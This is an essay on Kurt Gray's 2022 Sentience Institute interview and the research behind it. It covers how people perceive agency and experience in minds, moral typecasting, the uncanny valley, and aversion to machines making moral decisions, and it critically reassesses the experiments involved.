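# Kurt Gray on How People Perceive Minds in Robots: The Sentience Institute Interview of 2022

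## The interview and Gray's account of how people perceive minds

Kurt Gray is a social psychologist who studies how people judge whether other beings can think and feel, and how those judgements shape their moral views. He explained this work to a general audience in the Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), the nineteenth episode of the institute's podcast. The episode came out on 31 October 2022 and runs for about 59 minutes. The host was Michael Dello-Iacovo, then strategy lead and a researcher at the institute. The podcast is about finding effective ways to widen humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account, and much of the interview is about whether AI could one day belong in it. Gray was then a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He has since moved to Ohio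 State University, where his faculty page, *Dr. Kurt Gray*, lists him as holder of the Weary Foundation Endowed Chair in Social Psychology.

Gray came to psychology from geophysics, where he had used electrical measurements to look for natural gas. His research group, the Deepest Beliefs Lab, used to be called the Mind Perception and Morality Lab. The older name is closer to his thesis behind the interview, that people base their moral judgements on how they perceive other minds.

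Gray begins with the old philosophical problem of other minds. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts or sensations. On a video call, he tells Dello-Iacovo, all he sees is a face on a screen, and for all he knows there is a mechanical skeleton under it. People therefore have to infer minds from the outside. Mind perception is the judgment of how far another being can think and feel, and two observers can judge the same being differently. Gray's parents own two akitas. He sees the dogs staring at a wall and thinking about nothing, while his parents see animals that feel nostalgic or worry about the state of the government. Anthropomorphism is crediting a being with more mind than most people would, and dehumanisation is denying the minds of people who plainly have them.

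The example doesn't show what the akitas feel. Gray's studies measure what observers perceive, and a change in their perception isn't evidence of a change in the dog or the machine. *Two minds vs two philosophies*, a paper on his lab's website, goes further and calls questions such as whether machines can think "ultimately unanswerable", because other minds are inaccessible. The psychology doesn't depend on that stronger claim. The paper also acknowledges that perceptions of mind generally track objective tests of mental ability, which would be hard to establish if there were no mental ability to test.

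When asked what a mind is, Gray says that he gets the question all the time and never has a good answer, even though he has written a book with the word in its title. His working description is that a mind takes in information, transforms it through beliefs and other internal states, and produces behaviour. He adds that there is also something it is like to be a mind, such as feeling love or seeing red. He can run his surveys without a definition because he asks people about particular capacities.

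### Agency and experience

Gray sorts those capacities into two groups. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and to feel things such as pain, fear or joy. In the interview he says people usually see dogs as feeling more than thinking, a corporation like Google as thinking more than feeling, ordinary adults as doing both and rocks as doing neither. Most people see robots as able to think but not feel.

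The two groups come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), a one-page article by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, all then at Harvard. They questioned the common assumption that things simply have more or less mind. They put surveys online about 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions, posture and babble. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a five-point scale. The study collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, or about 100 for each question.

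The team then averaged the ratings to give each character one score on each capacity, and calculated how strongly each pair of capacities correlated across the characters. Hunger and fear, for example, correlate strongly if the characters that score high on one also score high on the other. The team used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could reproduce these correlations. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for. Each capacity contributes one unit of variation, so the eigenvalues for 18 capacities add up to 18. The two largest were 15.85 and 1.46, which are 88% and 8% of 18, the shares of the variance that Gray and colleagues report. No other factor had an eigenvalue above 1, the customary cut-off, below which a factor accounts for less variation than a single capacity does.

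Eleven capacities fell mainly under experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Seven fell mainly under agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The supplement by Gray and colleagues gives the loadings, which show how closely each capacity follows each factor. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Consciousness (0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency) and thought (0.68 and 0.73) load about equally on both.

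The 88% figure is the share of variance explained by the first factor before rotation, the step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. Rotation redistributes the explained variance between the factors without changing the total. After rotation, experience and agency each explain roughly 48% of the variance, since the squares of their published loadings add up to about 8.7 and 8.6. The article calls the unrotated 88% factor "experience", but a factor that large is more general, close to an overall amount of mind. On these numbers, the old idea of a single scale from no mind to full mind accounts for most of how people rank such a mixed set of characters.

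The evidence for a second dimension rests on the remaining 8%, and on only 13 characters. Thousands of surveys make each character's average rating more reliable, but they don't add characters to the correlations. Respondents rated adults high on both dimensions, infants and animals as having experience but little agency, and the dead woman as having neither. Only God and Kismet were rated as having agency but little experience. The second dimension might well have been weaker without those two, and stronger if the survey had included more machines, companies or gods.

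The best argument for keeping agency and experience apart comes from the personal judgements. When people were asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they were asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Both differences were statistically significant, and a single scale of mind could not produce this reversal. Gray and colleagues connect the results to a distinction that goes back to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong and bear responsibility for it, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them and be owed protection. The exact correlations are less certain because they are based on only 13 characters. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.49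 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82, and from about −0.38 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.22.

### How many dimensions?

Other researchers have found anywhere from one to five dimensions. The most thorough challenge came from Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. Each participant rated how capable one being was of 40 different things. In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what such things can do. Three factors accounted for 36%, 31% and 18% of the variance. The "body" factor included hunger, pain and tiredness. The "heart" factor included pride, guilt and embarrassment, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong. The "mind" factor included seeing, remembering and working toward a goal. Three more studies produced the same structure, the last with 21 beings and objects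 ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

The two designs measure different things. In 2007, one respondent compared all the characters on joy and another compared them all on pain, so joy and pain could fall on the same dimension only because the same characters tended to rank high on both. That shows how people tell beings apart, but it does not show that anyone thinks of joy and pain as closely related. When one person rates a beetle on 40 capacities, the links come from that person's own pattern of answers. Someone who says the beetle can feel hunger will probably say it can also feel pain, but not pride. Hunger and pride therefore fall on separate dimensions, though both might rise together across a range of beings from frogs to adults.

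Weisman and colleagues checked whether their longer list of capacities had produced the third factor. They repeated the 2007 survey with 248 adults and again found two dimensions, which explained 42% and 39% of the variance after rotation. They contrast these shares with the earlier 88% and 8%, but the comparable 2007 figures are about 48% each. They then used all 40 capacities in the 2007 format with 549 adults and still found two dimensions, so the extra capacities did not create the third factor. The check does not separate the effects of two differences in the 2007 format, in which respondents compare characters and the analyst averages their answers before looking for structure. Averaging discards the disagreements between people that the beetle and robot studies depend on.

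Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also analysed individual answers and found three dimensions, but different ones: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, which covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. When he asked people which capacities they would want a robot to have, their answers formed five dimensions. He points out that Wegner himself, with Kozak and Marsh, had reported three dimensions in 2006, a year before the article that reported two. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, recovered agency and experience in American and Canadian samples, but in Fiji they found three factors, the additional one containing items about social relationships.

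*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead that people perceive minds along a single dimension. In four studies, psychology students rated 40 to 43 beings and things, including a rock, a virus, a court of law and Siri, on six to nine capacities. One dimension accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance, and nearly all of the nine statistical tests in the paper favoured keeping only one. Those shares are very close to the 88% that the first dimension accounted for in the 2007 study, so the dispute is less about the data than about how large a second dimension must be to count. One of the nine tests, the broken-stick rule, compares each factor with the share it would get if the variance were divided at random. With 18 capacities, a second factor needs an eigenvalue of about 2.5 to pass, so the one in 2007, at 1.46, would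 have failed too.

Such rules measure a dimension's size, but a small dimension can still predict something important, as the punishment and harm questions suggest. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that their short list of capacities may not cover the breadth of mental life. They also averaged across participants before the analysis, so their single dimension, like Gray's two, describes how people rank beings. Agency and experience summarize that ranking well but are a poor list of what people think a mind contains. Gray's wording in the interview is compatible with this, since he speaks of two "broad" dimensions and admits that he is not sure where beliefs fit. In the data of Weisman and colleagues, holding beliefs was grouped with pride and guilt in the "heart" dimension.

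### Moral typecasting

The links between agency and blame, and between experience and protection, lead to what Gray calls moral typecasting, the part of the theory he explains at greatest length. People, he says, sort the characters in a moral story into doers and receivers, and once they have put someone in one role they struggle to see that person in the other. In an action film, the audience hardly worries when Arnold Schwarzenegger is stabbed, shot and punched, but is appalled when the villain lightly slaps the victim. Gray argues that Schwarzenegger's muscles don't explain this, because people also expect Gandhi and Mother Teresa to endure pain that would defeat anyone else. People see villains the same way, since they are doers too.

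Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, tested the idea in seven sets of studies. In one, 38 people imagined 14 individuals stepping barefoot on a piece of glass. The list had heroes (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama, Martin Luther King Jr.), villains (Hitler, Osama bin Laden, the serial killer Ted Bundy), three people in vulnerable positions, such as an orphan, and five neutral figures, such as a radiology technician. Participants picked a face from a pain chart to show how much each would suffer, and rated how much blame or praise each deserved for their actions. Extreme blame and extreme praise both counted as high moral agency. Across the 14 targets, moral agency and perceived pain correlated at −0.67. This changed little when the researchers left out the villains (−0.64) or the heroes (−0.66). In a second version, participants guessed how long each person could hold a hand in ice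 water, and the correlation was −0.78. The choice of targets makes these correlations look stronger, because the list leaves out most of the people between the extremes.

In another study, 83 participants handed out an imaginary drug. Half had tablets that caused a few minutes of pain, and half had tablets that caused pleasure. For each pair of people on a list, participants divided three tablets between the two. They gave the most pain to Bundy, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a schoolteacher and a radiology technician, and the least to an orphan and a rape victim. The order was reversed for pleasure. "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain," one participant said of the Dalai Lama. However, the instructions had reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which encouraged them to allocate tablets by sensitivity rather than, say,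 by what each person deserved. Gray and Wegner also acknowledge a wider limitation. Many of their studies asked for direct comparisons between two people because some of the effects were harder to detect in pretests without them.

The trade-off between agency and experience in typecasting seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, in which adults scored high on both. Gray and Wegner respond by rotating the two axes 45 degrees, so that one measures how much mind a being has overall (agency plus experience) and the other measures the contrast between the two (agency minus experience). An ordinary adult has a high sum and a contrast near zero. Typecasting changes the contrast. People who hear that a man is a hero see him as having more agency relative to experience, and people who hear that he is a victim see the reverse, but both groups still see him as having far more mind overall than a frog.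 Agency and experience can therefore rise together from frogs to humans and still trade off among humans. The rotation shows only that the two findings are compatible; the evidence for the trade-off has to come from the typecasting experiments.

Those experiments also indicate that general competence is not enough to produce the trade-off, which seems to require a moral deed. In one, 103 people read about two men, Jeffrey and Michael, who both trip and scrape their hands. When Jeffrey had earlier talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying, participants thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey. When Jeffrey had only talked him into booking certain flights, they saw no difference in pain, although they judged Jeffrey the more intentional of the two in both stories. The ability to plan should therefore not be enough to make someone look insensitive to pain.

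Later evidence is mixed. Klein and colleagues repeated one comparison from the 2009 paper in Many Labs 2, a large replication project of 2018. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a success, with a slightly larger effect than the original. But that comparison shows only that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, which most theories would predict. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its six studies found that people attribute less agency to those who do harm, whereas typecasting implies they should attribute more. This lower perceived agency helped explain why participants gave wrongdoers less moral standing. The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured agency differently. Gray and Wegner mostly inferred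 moral agency from blame, praise and intention, while Khamitov and colleagues meant qualities such as rationality and self-control. An observer can blame a murderer severely and still think him irrational. Typecasting can therefore still hold for blame and pain, but there is a weaker case for treating a villain as high in agency in the sense of the 2007 survey.

Gray considers typecasting a powerful tendency but "not a physical law". He grants that people can see themselves and those closest to them as both agents and patients. Even with a best friend, though, he thinks the tendency returns, depending on whether the friend is describing something terrible that happened to them or something good they did for others. When Dello-Iacovo asks whether someone like Gandhi, who went on hunger strikes, might really have been tougher than other people, Gray agrees that the perception has some basis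 but compares it to a stereotype that people stretch too far. Children are baffled the first time they see a parent cry, and hospitals overwork doctors because everyone assumes that doctors can take it.

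## Why machines that seem to feel disturb people

In the Sentience Institute interview, Gray attributes people's unease with some robots to the common view that robots can think but not feel. People don't mind a machine that works out the best route for a set of flights. He argues that they expect machines to do jobs such as vacuuming the floor but consider feelings off limits to machines. A robot that looks as if it could love, be afraid or suffer breaks that expectation, and Gray thinks people find this mismatch creepy.

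### The uncanny valley

Gray offers this as an explanation of the uncanny valley, the proposed drop in how much people like robots or figures that look almost human. Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in 1970 in an obscure Japanese journal called *Energy* and called it *bukimi no tani*. According to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), the English phrase first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

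*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the first English translation Mori authorised, describes a graph with human likeness on one axis and the viewer's affinity on the other. An industrial robot arm sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. The line then drops below zero into the valley. Near the bottom, Mori places a realistic prosthetic hand, which passes for real until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip. The line then climbs to a second peak, where he places a healthy living person. Movement makes all the slopes steeper. A robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka smiled using 29 pairs of artificial facial muscles, and the smile became creepy at half speed.

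Mori based his uncanny valley hypothesis on examples rather than measurements. He wrote that he had not yet thought deeply about the cause, but he suspected an instinct for self-preservation, since a person who dies drops from the second peak of his graph into the valley. *No Place for Robots*, a reassessment of his essay, objects that people now treat the hypothesis almost as a law of nature.

Gray doubts that a robot can ever escape the uncanny valley. Dello-Iacovo looks fully human on the video call, but Gray says he would be creeped out if Dello-Iacovo opened his head to reveal a circuit board, however realistic the face. Even then there would remain what Gray calls the experience gap, the difference people expect between humans and machines in their capacity to feel. He grants that if he couldn't tell the caller was a machine, the caller would be human for all practical purposes, so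 his doubt applies only to machines that people know are machines.

Mori is closer to this view than the image of climbing suggests. The only example he gives for the top of the second peak is a living person, and he advised designers to aim for the first peak and not risk the second. He recommended stylish artificial hands, perhaps modelled on one that a carver of Buddhist statues had made in plain wood. The prosthetic hand he describes also becomes eerie when someone discovers that it is artificial, much like Gray's caller. But it fits Gray's explanation less well in another respect, because a hand hardly seems able to love or be afraid.

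Gray is less consistent about whether the unease lasts. He also says that people get used to robots with feelings, like the man in the film *Her* who falls in love with the voice on his phone. If so, the experience gap might be a first reaction that fades.

### The three experiments of 2012

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) tested the explanation on people they recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and Gray and Wegner averaged the three ratings. Participants used the same scale to rate the machine's or person's capacity for pain and fear (experience) and for planning and self-control (agency).

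In the first experiment, 120 people watched 12 seconds of video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with its wiring exposed. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer described as simply very powerful, as able to plan and act independently, or as able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he couldn't plan or set goals, or that he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear.

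| What participants saw or read about | Unease | Perceived agency | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar, face showing | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Kaspar, from behind | 1.32 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary powerful computer | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.03 |
| Computer with agency | 1.36 | 3.97 | 1.03 |
| Computer with feelings | 3.27 | 1.83 | 4.53 |
| Normal man | 1.88 | 4.14 | 3.68 |
| Man without agency | 1.98 | 2.30 | 4.10 |
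| Man without feelings | 2.88 | 3.50 | 1.70 |

Adding agency to the computer or removing it from the man made no significant difference to unease. People were more uneasy when the computer was given feelings, and also when the man was stripped of them. A dislike of strong signs of feeling would not explain the unease about the man. Gray and Wegner conclude that people are uneasy when a being has feelings it should lack, or lacks feelings it should have. They connect the man to psychopaths and to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like ordinary people but have no conscious experience. In the interview, Gray uses the killer in *American Psycho* to make the same point.

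Kaspar's face made people more uneasy and also led them to see more experience in the robot, but no more agency. Gray and Wegner then used mediation analysis to test whether the face unsettles people because it makes Kaspar seem able to feel. The face added 0.41 points of perceived experience. Judging by the published statistics, each extra point of perceived experience went with roughly 0.3 points more unease among people who saw the same view. Multiplying the two gives about 0.12 points, a little over a quarter of the 0.45-point difference in unease, so on these figures most of the difference came from something else about the face. Gray and Wegner used the Sobel test, which divides this product by its standard error. The result was 2.28, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so they concluded that perceived experience explains the unease at least in part.

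A mediation analysis also can't establish the direction of causation. Someone who finds Kaspar creepy may suspect for that reason that it can feel. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so they manipulated experience directly in the second experiment.

That experiment has the largest effect of the three, but the comparison is uneven. The description of a feeling computer raised perceived experience by 3.5 points, while the description of a planning computer raised perceived agency by only 2.1. The feeling computer's description also mentioned hunger and fear, which are unpleasant, and readers might have found a computer that enjoyed music easier to accept. Only about 15 people read each version.

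Participants also reported little unease. Of the eight averages, only the one for the feeling computer is above the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated the picture of a normal man slightly more unnerving than Kaspar's face. The two ratings come from different groups, but they make it hard to place Kaspar at the bottom of an uncanny valley. The first experiment couldn't show a valley, because that takes at least three degrees of human likeness and Gray and Wegner compared two views of one robot. The experimenters there also knew which video each participant was watching, and could have influenced the answers without meaning to. In the other two experiments, they did not know which version a participant had.

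The ratings also qualify the claim that people grant machines agency but not experience. Participants agreed almost unanimously that an ordinary computer feels nothing, but they also rated its agency at only 1.83, and Kaspar scored little higher. In a supplementary survey, 28 people rated how well words for agency and experience described typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher on both, and the gap was no wider for experience than for agency. Gray and Wegner suggest that people emphasise agency when they describe the human mind explicitly, while their emotional reactions depend on experience. That is possible, but the special expectation about feeling did not show up when the researchers asked about it directly, so they had to infer it from the unease it was supposed to explain.

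### Appearance, belief and the first second

Karl MacDorman, one of the two translators of Mori's essay, objected in 2024 that describing a computer as able to feel does not test how people react to its appearance. Mori's hypothesis was about how things look and move, and the supercomputer in the second experiment did not look human. Gray and Wegner intended this, because if a plain computer becomes unnerving once it can feel, an odd face can't be the reason. The experiment shows that a belief about a machine's mind can unsettle people, but not that the same belief is what unsettles them when they look at an android, a robot built to resemble a human.

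Gray and Wegner thought the effect had several causes. They pointed out that monkeys seem to show it too, which suggests that it does not always depend on perceiving a mind. Yam et al. (2021), which Gray co-wrote, lists other possible causes, including confusion about what category a robot belongs to, its resemblance to a corpse, and facial features arranged in unexpected ways.

Separating these causes requires changing a machine's apparent mind without changing its looks, or the reverse. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Beware Emotional Robots* (2017) reports on a study in which a character looked the same throughout while observers held different beliefs about its mind. The headline's conclusion, that giving artificial beings feelings could backfire, agrees with Gray's. But in a doctoral thesis that included a virtual-reality study of both appearance and type of mind, Ratajczyk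 found that appearance was the main influence on eeriness. Whether the mind matched the appearance affected how likeable the character was and how realistic its behaviour seemed. This supports MacDorman on eeriness but leaves some role for the mismatch Gray describes.

Robots may also disturb people by breaking expectations that have nothing to do with feeling. In the British Psychological Society's *Eroding the uncanny valley*, Burcu Ayşen Ürgen of Bilkent University discusses Spot, an all-metal robot that jumps over boxes without falling. Spot has no human face and shows no emotion, yet it unnerves some viewers. Ürgen attributes this to movements they did not expect from such a machine.

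In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020) offer a rival to Gray's account that also emphasizes perceived minds. They propose that people see a mind in an android at first glance and then stop seeing one. On Gray's account, they argue, people should first take the android for a lifeless object and then see more mind in it as they look. Wang and colleagues showed 58 students 57 faces of humans, androids and mechanical-looking robots, and asked them to rate how alive each face looked from 1 to 6. The average for android faces fell from 3.14 after a tenth of a second to 2.44 after half a second and 2.37 after a full second. Human faces stayed around 5 and mechanical ones around 1.

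In their second study, they tried to interrupt the withdrawal. Two groups of 22 students saw each face intact for a tenth of a second, and then a filtered version that kept only its fine detail or only its coarse shapes. Ratings of the androids no longer fell with longer viewing, and the faces became a little less uncanny, from 4.39 to 3.99 on a six-point scale in one group and from 4.07 to 3.83 in the other.

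The order of the tasks weakens this result. Each student rated the same faces in two successive rounds, one unfiltered and one filtered. At the shortest exposure, neither round involved any filtering, yet the first group rated the androids 3.46 for aliveness in the unfiltered round and only 2.69 in the filtered one, most likely because the students had already seen the faces. Familiarity could also have made the faces less uncanny. It could have contributed to the decline in the first study too, where the longer exposures always came later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated viewing may have distorted the ratings.

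Their measure also differs from Gray's, since a face can look alive without looking able to feel pain. Gray and Wegner made no prediction about the first second of viewing. But the rival account fits some of Gray's own material well. Gray has already taken the caller for a human being when the caller opens his head, and Gray then stops seeing a person there.

### Chatbots and lonely observers

Gray and Wegner predicted in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving even without a body. The history of chatbots gives this prediction little support. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam and colleagues, describes ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. One version imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Many users believed they were talking to a human and felt better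 understood. In 2022 a Google engineer became convinced that the company's chatbot was sentient, and he lost his job after defending it.

The chapter's conclusion about such cases differs from that of the 2012 experiments. Gray and his co-authors argue that people are fundamentally unsure whether a machine is a mere device or a near-replacement for a human. They expect the trouble to come in what they call the "questionable zone", where a machine is more humanlike than a simple object but not humanlike enough to seem fully human. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines disturb people by violating a fixed expectation that they cannot feel, because people who are unsure whether a chatbot feels have no such expectation. Gray's description in the interview, which came out a month before ChatGPT, fits the computer that scored 1.03 for experience in 2012, but it is a less reliable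 guide to systems that can talk fluently about their own feelings.

People also differ in how much mind they see in the same machine. Gray credits Adam Waytz, a Northwestern University psychologist and co-author of the chapter, with showing that very lonely people perceive more mind in all sorts of things, including robots. Gray gives the examples of a documentary about men who live with lifelike sex dolls and Tom Hanks befriending a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. The chapter also describes Geoff Gallagher, an Australian who bought a $6,000 robot called Emma for companionship after his mother died and two years later thought of her as his wife. Gray and colleagues list the desire for social connection among the reasons people see human minds in machines, along with a machine's human likeness and the desire to understand and predict its behavior.

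These stories fit the idea that loneliness makes people see minds, but they do not test it. Even if people who befriend machines are lonelier than others, the loneliness may have come first, time with machines may have deepened it, or something else, such as social anxiety, may cause both. People can also use a chatbot as a friend without believing that it can feel.

If lonely people see more feeling in machines, Gray's theory seems to imply that machines should unnerve them more, yet the people in his examples are drawn to machines. How people take a machine's apparent feelings may depend on what they want from it. According to an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people see robots as threats when the robots can criticise or replace them, and as friends when the robots can serve them. The essay's reading list includes a 2021 paper by Kai Chi Yam, Gray and others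 whose title states that people "prefer—and forgive—service robots with perceived feelings". By contrast, according to the handbook chapter, people dislike the idea of a humanlike robot boss, especially one that gives negative feedback. Ratajczyk found that eerie reactions also varied with how strongly people believed that humans are essentially unique.

### Fear of resentful robots

Gray described another possible source of unease, based on then-unpublished studies led by his graduate student Danica Wilbanks. He said people fear that robots with feelings will resent being treated as slaves and rise up against their owners. The Kurt Gray Lab's website lists AI papers up to 2025, but none on this fear. The studies may have appeared elsewhere, but for now the finding rests on Gray's brief description, which gave no sample size or measured effect.

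To revolt, robots would have to plan and act as well as feel resentment, so fear of a revolt depends on perceived agency as well as experience. That fear is unlikely to explain the 2012 results, because participants rated the feeling computer at 1.83 for agency, the same as the ordinary one, and still found it by far the most unnerving of the three.

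## Why people resist machines making moral decisions

In the Sentience Institute interview, Gray also says that people do not want machines to make moral decisions because they believe machines cannot feel. His examples are choosing which patient gets the only ventilator and which prisoner gets parole, where algorithms already make some recommendations. He asks listeners to imagine sitting in an open hospital gown when a robot doctor comes in and prescribes the treatment with the best odds. Gray says the robot is probably right, but the patient wants a doctor who sees their fear and chooses the treatment out of care for them.

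Laid out in steps, the reasoning he attributes to people is:

1. A good moral decision-maker cares about the people affected.
2. Caring requires feeling.
3. Machines cannot feel.
4. So machines are not good moral decision-makers.

This argument explains the resistance as long as people believe its premises, even if they are false. The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A triage program could give great weight to every patient's survival without feeling anything, and someone who counts that as caring would not reject the program on these grounds.

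Gray says machines that make moral decisions are biased because people build them with biased information. He compares them to automatic taps that often fail to detect dark skin because mostly white engineers developed them. But he thinks better data could make the machines less biased, and he doesn't defend the resistance to them or want to scrap them.

The argument seems to conflict with his earlier work, which tied blame to agency rather than experience. On that view, a machine that plans well and feels nothing might seem an ideal moral agent. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) acknowledge that discussions of moral agency seldom emphasise experience, but reply that Hume thought sentiment essential to moral decisions and that later research ties psychopaths' poor moral judgement to a lack of emotion. The two views are compatible if deserving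 blame for a decision differs from being fit to make it. For example, people can hold a psychopath fully responsible for a murder and still not want him to make moral decisions for others.

### The experiments of 2018

Bigman and Gray recruited people online in the United States and Canada, usually about 240 for each experiment. Half read about a machine making a decision, and half read about a human making the same one. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the decider was appropriate, should make such decisions, and should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged all three to get an acceptability score from 1 to 5.

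The driving experiment compared a human driver with an autonomous program. In the parole case, either a state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet made the decision. In the surgery story, a child faces permanent paralysis, and an operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents can't be reached, so either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. In the drone story, either Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

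| Decision | Story mentions compassion | Machine | Human | Gap through agency | Gap through experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | No | 2.80 | 4.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Parole | No | 1.80 | 3.42 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Drone strike, four children die | Yes | 1.69 | 2.97 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Same drone strike | No | 1.65 | 2.77 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
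| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | Yes | 1.90 | 3.53 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Surgery, child recovers | No | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.66 | 0.36 (not significant) |

People preferred the human in every case, even when the operation succeeded. In the larger drone experiment, success made both the human and the machine more acceptable as decision-makers, but it did not significantly change the gap between them. These results rule out the idea that people object only when a machine's decision ends badly, but people may still doubt the machine's reliability, since one successful operation could be luck.

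The last two columns show how much of the gap mediation analysis attributes to each perception. Bigman and Gray coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, a difference of two units, so the table doubles their coefficients to give points on the acceptability scale. For parole, agency accounts for 0.78 of the 1.62 points and experience for 0.18, while neither accounts for the rest. For the successful operation, only the path through agency was statistically significant. In both surgery experiments, the two paths add up to more than the gap because the machine scored slightly higher than the human, though not significantly, once the analysis held perceptions of mind constant.

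In the other four experiments, experience accounted for more of the aversion than agency did, as Gray's argument predicts. But in three of those, participants had read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had a great capacity for it. Bigman and Gray repeated the first drone experiment without these descriptions to check that the aversion did not depend on them. The aversion remained, but the share explained by experience fell from about two thirds to about half. The drop could be chance, but agency also accounted for more of the aversion than experience did in the parole and successful-surgery experiments, which left compassion out too.

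Their measure of experience also doesn't closely match caring. In the surgery and drone experiments, participants rated the decider's capacity for pain, happiness and fear. The parole experiment was the only one that also covered compassion, empathy and guilt, and experience explained least there, even though participants had read that victims' emotional testimony was important. Part of the problem may be statistical. Almost everyone gave the machines a score near 1 for experience, while the humans averaged between 3 and 4, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeming unable to feel from the effect of being a machine.

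Two other studies point towards agency. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gave 625 British participants nine stories about "Alice", such as one in which she favours some university applicants over others. Alice was either a human or a machine with high or low agency and experience. Zhang and colleagues modelled how wrong people found her actions based on how intentional they seemed, how harmful they seemed, and the two combined. The weights were 0.37 for intention and 0.20 for harm when Alice was human, and 0.22 and 0.33 when she was a machine. People therefore judged the machine more by results. Describing it as having more agency moved their judgements closer to the human pattern, but describing it as having more experience did not. The experiment tested how people judge actions after the fact, not who they think should decide. The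 Kurt Gray Lab also lists a 2024 paper by Oudah, Gray and others whose title links trust in machines to perceived agency, and altruism towards them to perceived experience.

### Giving the machine feelings or skill

The best evidence that feeling matters comes from an experiment about a human. Bigman and Gray asked 485 people about a Colonel Jones, who was described as having high or low agency and high or low experience, meaning the capacity to feel. People found him more acceptable with high experience than with low (3.24 against 2.76), and with high agency than with low (3.27 against 2.71). Because the descriptions varied at random, these differences show that each quality affects acceptability. Even with low experience, the colonel scored well above the 1.90 that CompNet received in a similar story. This compares different groups of people, but it suggests that a lack of feeling is only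 part of why people object to a machine.

If people reject machines for lacking feeling, a machine that seems to feel should be more acceptable. Dello-Iacovo asks whether a robot doctor would need real emotions or only a convincing display of them. "I think that'll be enough," Gray says of the display, and he estimates that it would work in 99% of cases. He compares it to clubs in Japan where businessmen pay women to listen to them as a girlfriend would. The men know they are paying, but the attention feels real in the moment.

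Bigman and Gray had already tried something like this. They played 240 people a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not a significant difference. The mediation analysis suggests that the expressive machine gained about 0.56 points of acceptability by seeming to have more agency and experience, but lost about 0.42 for some other reason. Bigman and Gray suspect that the uncanny valley explains the loss, which fits the numbers but is a guess.

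This doesn't refute Gray, because a score of 1.95 out of 5 means the show of feeling didn't convince people. He also argues that people respond to minds differently in everyday life than in surveys, where a question about a robot's feelings makes them stop and think. A patient talking to a kind robot might not stop to think. But his prediction went beyond his evidence, which so far shows that a moderate increase in apparent feeling brings little or no gain.

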